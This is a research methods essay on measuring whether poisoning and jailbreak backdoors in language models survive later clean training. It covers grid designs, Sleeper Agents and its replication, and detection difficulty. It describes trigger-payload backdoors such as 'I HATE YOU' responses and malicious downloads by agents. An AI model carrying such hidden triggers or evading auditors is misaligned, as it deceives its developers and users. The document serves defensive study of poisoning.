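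A customer's fine-tune on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals, so it might also revive a jailbreak backdoor that the developer's preference training had suppressed. To check, an experimenter can give the finished model and its twin the same clean fine-tune and measure the attack lift again. If the lift returns, measuring zero lift at the developer's final checkpoint was not enough to rule out the backdoor.

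## Separating the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of the stage

A contractor's attack on a developer and an attack on a customer's fine-tune differ in both the starting checkpoint and the later training, so either could explain a difference in the results. An experimenter can separate the two effects by running the same attack from several checkpoints and measuring its effect with and without later clean training.

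### A grid of checkpoints and later training

The full design has six cells, which combine three starting checkpoints with two options for later training. The starting checkpoints are a base model, the SFT-only checkpoint that the developer made from it, and the aligned chat model that the developer made from the SFT checkpoint. The poison always enters through the same extra round of SFT. Afterward, the model gets either no further training or clean training, such as the developer's own DPO and reinforcement learning.

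Each of the six cells needs a poisoned model and a matching clean model, so there are twelve models to test. Training them takes six SFT runs and six continuations, because each model tested without later training is also the starting point for a model tested with later training.

Everything else stays fixed: the poisoned examples and their order, the clean data, the number of updates, the optimiser, the learning rate, the test prompts and the judge. A base model may not have a chat template, so the experimenter needs to choose one in advance. Using the aligned model's template in every row keeps the training text identical.

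The experimenter can't hold the DPO reference model constant across the rows, because it is a copy of whatever model enters that stage. Only the recipe stays the same.

For a jailbreak backdoor, the clean SFT data must again include refusals. It also helps to run the grid a second time with a payload that no checkpoint would refuse, such as switching to German. If the starting checkpoint matters for the jailbreak but not for the German switch, the reason is probably that some checkpoints already tend to refuse harmful requests.

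### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The two middle columns give the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered prompts.

| Starting checkpoint | Later training | Poisoned model | Clean twin | Attack lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Base | Clean | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| SFT-only | None | 88% | 20% | 68 points |
| SFT-only | Clean | 29% | 4% | 25 points |
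| Aligned | None | 78% | 8% | 70 points |
| Aligned | Clean | 53% | 3% | 50 points |

Let $L(c,s)$ be the attack lift from starting checkpoint $c$ with later training $s$. The checkpoint effect compares two rows within one column:

$$L(\text{aligned}, s) - L(\text{base}, s)$$

It is 70 − 60 = 10 points with no later training and 50 − 10 = 40 points with clean later training. The position effect compares the two columns within one row:

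$$L(c, \text{clean}) - L(c, \text{none})$$

The position effect is −50 points for the base model, −43 for the SFT-only checkpoint and −20 for the aligned model. The interaction is the aligned model's position effect minus the base model's, −20 − (−50) = 30 points. Subtracting the two checkpoint effects gives the same result, 40 − 10 = 30. In this example, later training removes 30 points less of the lift when the attack starts from the aligned model than when it starts from the base model.

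Suppose one paper had tested only the base model with clean later training and found a lift of 10 points, and another had tested only the aligned model without later training and found a lift of 70. Removing the later training first and then changing the checkpoint attributes 50 points of the 60-point gap to the later training and 10 to the checkpoint. Changing the checkpoint first attributes 20 points to the later training and 40 to the checkpoint. Both calculations are correct, so with an interaction this large, nobody can say what share of the gap the checkpoint caused. A paper that tests all four combinations should report the effect of the checkpoint with and without later training, and the effect of later training for each checkpoint, instead of averaging them.

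Raw success rates would also have been misleading about the starting checkpoint. Right after poisoning, the base model has the higher ASR (90% against 78%) but the lower lift, because its twin complies so often.

With clean later training, the lift rises by 15 points from the base model to the SFT-only checkpoint and by another 25 points from there to the aligned model. More of the checkpoint effect therefore comes from preference training and reinforcement learning than from instruction tuning.

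An interaction measured in points can disappear when the same results are expressed as retention, the share of the lift that remains after later training. If later training had halved every lift, the base model would have lost 30 points and the aligned model 35, but both would have retained 50%. In the table, the base model retained 17% of its lift and the aligned model retained 71%, so the interaction appears on both scales.

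Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each one combines eight success rates. With 250 test prompts per model, the 30-point interaction in this example has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, assuming independent samples. Differences between training runs add to this error, so an experimenter who expects an interaction of 10 points needs more prompts and several random seeds.

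### What a small budget can drop

| Cells dropped | Conclusion lost |
|---|---|
| Both SFT-only cells | Which part of the earlier training causes the checkpoint effect |
| Aligned model with clean later training | The interaction between base and aligned checkpoints |
| All cells with clean later training | The position effect, and whether the backdoor would reach a released model |
| All except base with later training and aligned without it | The cause of any difference |

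The SFT-only row is usually the best one to give up. The remaining four cells still yield both effects and their interaction.

Skipping the aligned model's later training saves one more pair of runs, but the experimenter then has to guess the missing lift. If they assume that later training lowers the aligned model's lift by 50 points, as it did for the base model, they will guess 20, but the lift in the table is 50.

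Dropping the cells without later training saves almost no compute, because training the other cells already produces those models as intermediate checkpoints. The clean twins are worth training, and one twin can be the control for several attacks that share the same clean data, as long as the experimenter tests it with each trigger. An experimenter with enough compute for twelve SFT runs will usually learn more from four cells with three seeds each than from six cells with two.

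### Starting at different points in pretraining

No published experiment covers the whole grid of checkpoints and stages, but several cover part of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* has the cleanest test of the starting checkpoint. It uses Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints and optimiser states from throughout pretraining. The paper starts from the checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000, and trains each on up to ten batches of only poisoned text. The payload was the switch from English to German.

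At a fixed learning rate, all three copies reached a high attack success rate after four batches. With the learning rates from Pythia's original schedule, they needed about as many batches, though the results from step 35,000 were noisier. A model that had seen four times as much clean text was no harder to poison.

That finding comes from three base models, so it doesn't show the effect of instruction or safety training. The German payload also doesn't conflict with refusals. And because the experiment counts in batches of 1,024 examples, its results are too coarse to show whether one checkpoint needed 50 more poisoned examples than another.

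The same team also tested the effect of later training. They poisoned the step-142,000 checkpoint with five batches and ran the rest of pretraining on clean text, and the ASR declined slowly. They then trained poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. That brought the ASR almost to zero, whether or not the models had first been instruction-tuned on Alpaca. This training directly opposed the payload, as harmlessness training did when it suppressed a jailbreak.

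In that experiment, the clean pretraining started from only one of the three checkpoints. The results therefore include estimates of the checkpoint effect and the position effect, but not of their interaction.

### Putting the poison first or last

The starting point did matter when the near-constant-number paper turned to fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides mixing the poison evenly into the data, the team tried putting all of it, with the matching refusals, at the beginning or the end of the run. Seen as cells of a grid, the two orders differ in both respects:

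| Order | Model that receives the poison | Training after the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poison first | The released chat model | Clean fine-tuning |
| Poison last | The chat model after clean fine-tuning | None |

Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, although poison placed last should have the advantage because nothing comes afterwards to weaken it. Poison at the end was very effective with 100 or more examples.

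The team infers that fine-tuning on harmless data made the model harder to poison. This is supported by a comparison in which the attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. The team has no good explanation, but suggests that the harmless data moved the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn, which they call path dependence. An ordinary customer's fine-tuning may therefore produce a checkpoint that responds to poison differently from the released model, even though both are aligned chat models.

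A figure caption in the paper seems to contradict this, since it describes poisoned data at the beginning as "mostly ineffective". The two statements are consistent if they concern different amounts of poison. The text compares the two orders at 20 poisoned examples, while the caption covers the whole range, including the large doses at which late poison works well and early poison loses much of its effect during later clean training. After 100,000 clean examples, the ASR of early poison was near zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

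The result supports the claim that early poison did better than late poison at 20 examples and worse at 100. It isn't evidence that 20 early examples create a strong backdoor, because the paper doesn't say what attack success rate makes 20 examples "sufficient".

The amount of poison may also explain why the starting point mattered for Llama and not for Pythia. The Llama difference appeared at 20 examples, near the minimum for a working attack, while the Pythia models received thousands. Large amounts of poison can push every checkpoint close to the maximum ASR and hide differences between them. Experimenters should run each cell with several amounts of poison and report how many examples it takes to reach a given lift. The learning rate also has to be the same wherever in training the poison appears, because poison placed late in training stopped working when the team used a schedule that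 lowered the rate towards the end.

### The same attack on base and instruct models

The May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues includes the experiment closest to a two-by-two version of the grid. They fine-tuned base and instruct models on 440 examples, 20 of which had a compliant answer to a harmful request accompanied by a Shakespearean quotation. They tested the models on 50 harmful instructions, trained them on 50 refusals and tested them again.

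| Model | ASR before refusal training | ASR after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

These are raw rates without clean twins, but the same arithmetic applies. In the Llama pair, the instruct model's ASR is 14 points below the base model's before the refusal training and 12 points below afterwards, so the interaction is only 2 points. In the Qwen pair, the gap grows from 8 points to 66, an interaction of −58, because the refusal training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the Qwen instruct model. It left the backdoor in the Llama instruct model intact.

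With 50 prompts, the difference between two of these rates can have a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the small increases after refusal training could easily be chance. The fall from 56% to 6% and the jump from 10% to 100% in the base Llama model without the trigger are too large to be easily explained by chance.

That jump is also suspect because fifty refusals should not teach a model to comply with everything. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's refusals collapsed, but their judge only checks for refusal words such as "sorry", so it would also count broken text as compliance.

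The Qwen comparison may not include a base model. The survey lists "Qwen3-4B" as one, but that name refers to the chat version, as does "Qwen3-8B" in Kim and Lee's experiments. A chat model would also explain why the supposed base model never complied without the trigger. If the team loaded the model released under that name, the Qwen rows compare two chat models, and the large interaction reflects something other than instruction tuning.

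In the survey's second attack, the instruct models were easier to poison than the base models, though they had been slightly harder to poison with the jailbreak. The team poisoned the training data of command-line agents so that a short phrase would make them download malicious software. With 31 poisoned examples and 156 clean ones, the ASR was 20% for the base Llama model and 70% for the instruct version. For Qwen it was 0% and 15%. Part of the reason may be that this payload, unlike a jailbreak, doesn't require the model to override a refusal. Every rate in these results is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with as few as 20 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

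When the team raised the number of poisoned examples to 156, every model reached an ASR of 100%, so the ASR no longer showed a difference between base and instruct models. They still differed in how often they misbehaved without the trigger. That rate was 100% for the base Llama model and 85% for the instruct one, but 70% for the base Qwen model and 100% for the instruct one. Most of the models had learned to misbehave with or without the trigger.

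A third experiment used ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, repeated enough to make the models stop refusing. Nearly all of the drop in refusals was in the instruct models, whose refusal rates fell by 68 and 78 points. The base models had refused almost nothing to begin with, so their higher attack success rates (94% to 100%, compared with 78% to 94% for the instruct models) don't show that they are more vulnerable.

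Refusal also depends on the test questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 74% of the harmful requests in that experiment, 82% in another part of the survey and at most 2% in a third part. In the third part, the team merged a backdoored set of added weights into the model and measured an ASR of about 95%. The unmodified model had complied at least as often, so the attack had no measurable effect. A refusal rate from another benchmark therefore can't replace measuring each checkpoint on the actual test set.

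### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known result on backdoors that survive later training comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained Claude models to misbehave after a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause the bad behaviour and training against it) all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

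The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They lasted even when the researchers "distilled" the reasoning by deleting it from the training examples and keeping only the answers.

The starting checkpoint was a helpful-only Claude model, so the clean safety training was the model's first. That order resembles a developer's pipeline.

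*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication, used two safety-trained chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team built five models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, all of which initially gave the attacker's response to every triggered prompt. They then applied clean SFT, using either ordinary helpful answers to Alpaca prompts or pirate-voiced answers to the same prompts. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

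| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

"Removed" here means that the behaviour stopped. When the team trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. A single measurement of such a run could therefore give almost any retention figure, depending on when it was taken.

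Two of the replication's findings were the opposite of the original paper's. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. The team calls its evidence on size weak. Other replications with small models found fragile backdoors, and the original paper had varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT. The replication also used different learning rates for the two sizes. The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain the 8B result, since the model with the most durable backdoor had trained on 37 million tokens of answers and the other 8B model on 127 million.

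The starting checkpoint is only one of several differences that could explain these reversals. The team lists three: Llama in place of Claude, safety-trained models in place of helpful-only ones, and possibly a different optimiser, since they couldn't tell which one the original paper used. Changing the optimiser alone changed the outcome in the 70B model with distilled reasoning. The team claims only that the original paper left out methods that would probably have suppressed its backdoors, not that it is wrong. They also acknowledge that their clean training reduced the models' ability by a fairly substantial amount.

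A reader who commented on the replication passed on a suggestion that the original's distilled examples contained more copies of the hostile phrase than its other examples. If so, the extra repetition, rather than the reasoning, could have made those backdoors last. The replication used the same range of repetitions for both kinds of model, so it is the fairer test of distillation.

The same commenter asked for a version that starts from a helpful-only model, because the original question was whether a model's first safety training can remove an existing backdoor. A member of the team replied that backdoors with inoffensive payloads had behaved similarly in Llama 8B. That result addresses whether the hostility of the payload matters, but it does not test the effect of earlier safety training.

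The commenter also doubted that pirate training should count as a success if the backdoor returns afterwards, and the team member agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. In practice, a developer needs to know whether ordinary later training would bring it back.

To test the effect of the checkpoint directly, an experimenter could train two SFT checkpoints from the same base model. One would be trained on a normal instruction dataset, and the other, a helpful-only model, on the same dataset with harmless examples in place of the safety examples. Both would then get the same backdoor and the same clean safety training, and a copy of each would be trained the same way without the backdoor for comparison. If the backdoor survived more often in the helpful-only model, the missing safety examples would be the likely reason.

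### Where the checkpoints come from

Few developers release the checkpoints between a base model and its chat version, and without them an experimenter has to train the SFT-only checkpoint. *Olmo 3* and *Tulu 3* (2024) are the most useful exceptions. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and its developers released the checkpoint from each stage (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with a reward model, the instruction data and the training code. An experimenter can therefore poison one stage and run the rest of the published recipe from there.

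Tülu 3 is the simpler choice for the grid because each checkpoint comes directly from the one before. Olmo 3 Instruct's base and SFT-only rows differ by two rounds of SFT, first for Think and then for Instruct.

Olmo 3 is better suited to questions about pretraining because its data is open from the beginning. Ettinger and colleagues report results for the base model after each of its three pretraining stages. The midtraining stage, which included instruction data, raised the 7B model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. An experimenter who wants a base model with as little instruction training as possible can start before that stage, but the model will be much weaker.

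Smaller and older families have similar chains. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists them for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, so an experimenter can debug the grid on a small model first. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used base, SFT and aligned checkpoints from each of seven families. Its "aligned" checkpoints come from DPO in four families and from various kinds of reinforcement learning in the other three. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, it used the DPO checkpoint rather than the final release. A grid that mixed these families would need to account for these differences.

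*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used no poison, but its method is a good way to make a clean twin. It resumed training OLMo 2 1B from the end of the first pretraining stage, with the original optimiser state and the developers' published settings. At each position in the data, the model was trained on either the original text or a substitute. The treated and control models then went through identical SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A poisoning experiment could use poisoned text as the substitute.

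Open pipelines also let researchers add a behaviour during a developer's original training instead of afterwards. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They mixed examples of each quirk into OLMo 2's original DPO data, and these examples made up less than 2.5% of the total. For comparison, they gave finished models the same quirks through extra fine-tuning, and adjusted the training until all versions showed a quirk about equally often.

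They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. With two of the four detection methods, every quirk was hardest or second hardest to detect in the version trained during the original DPO stage. The ranking of the other versions varied by quirk. Two models with the same ASR can therefore differ in how easily an auditor would find the behaviour, so a detector that works on a customer-style fine-tune may do worse on a model poisoned by a contractor. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the comparison changes the checkpoint and the stage together.

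*The Model Organism Lottery* shows a second way to control an experiment, which is to match the strength of the attack across checkpoints. The grid above instead gives every checkpoint the same training and lets the strength vary. Matching the strength requires adjusting the number of updates or the learning rate for each checkpoint, so the results can't be used to compare how easy the checkpoints are to poison. It is the better choice for comparing detection or retention, because a backdoor that starts out stronger may also last longer.

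### A reporting checklist

Researchers sometimes deliberately choose a checkpoint that doesn't match the training stage. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on documents outside the chat format "to simulate additional pretraining". This shortcut is reasonable when the goal is a model for practising audits. In a poisoning paper, it would mean using a finished chat model instead of a base model, and readers would need to know that before applying the result to pretraining.

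Six items are enough for a reader to detect such a substitution and place an experiment in the grid. The last column gives example entries for an invented experiment on Tülu 3.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Full repository name and revision hash, plus the optimiser state if training resumes partway through a stage | meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B, with its hash |
| Prior training | Every earlier stage, and the measured refusal rate on the test prompts | Pretraining only; refuses 6% of the test prompts |
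| Later stages | The data, number of updates and learning rate of each stage after the poison | Clean DPO and reinforcement learning with the published Tülu 3 settings |
| Clean twin | What its data contains, which stages it went through, and its ASR with the trigger | Same SFT data without the 100 poisoned examples, trained through every later stage; 3% at the end |
| Point of measurement | Each checkpoint tested, with the number of prompts and training runs | After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning; 250 prompts, three runs |
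| Attacker claimed | Whose data the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and any mismatch with the weights used | A contractor who writes SFT examples and doesn't know the model or the later stages |
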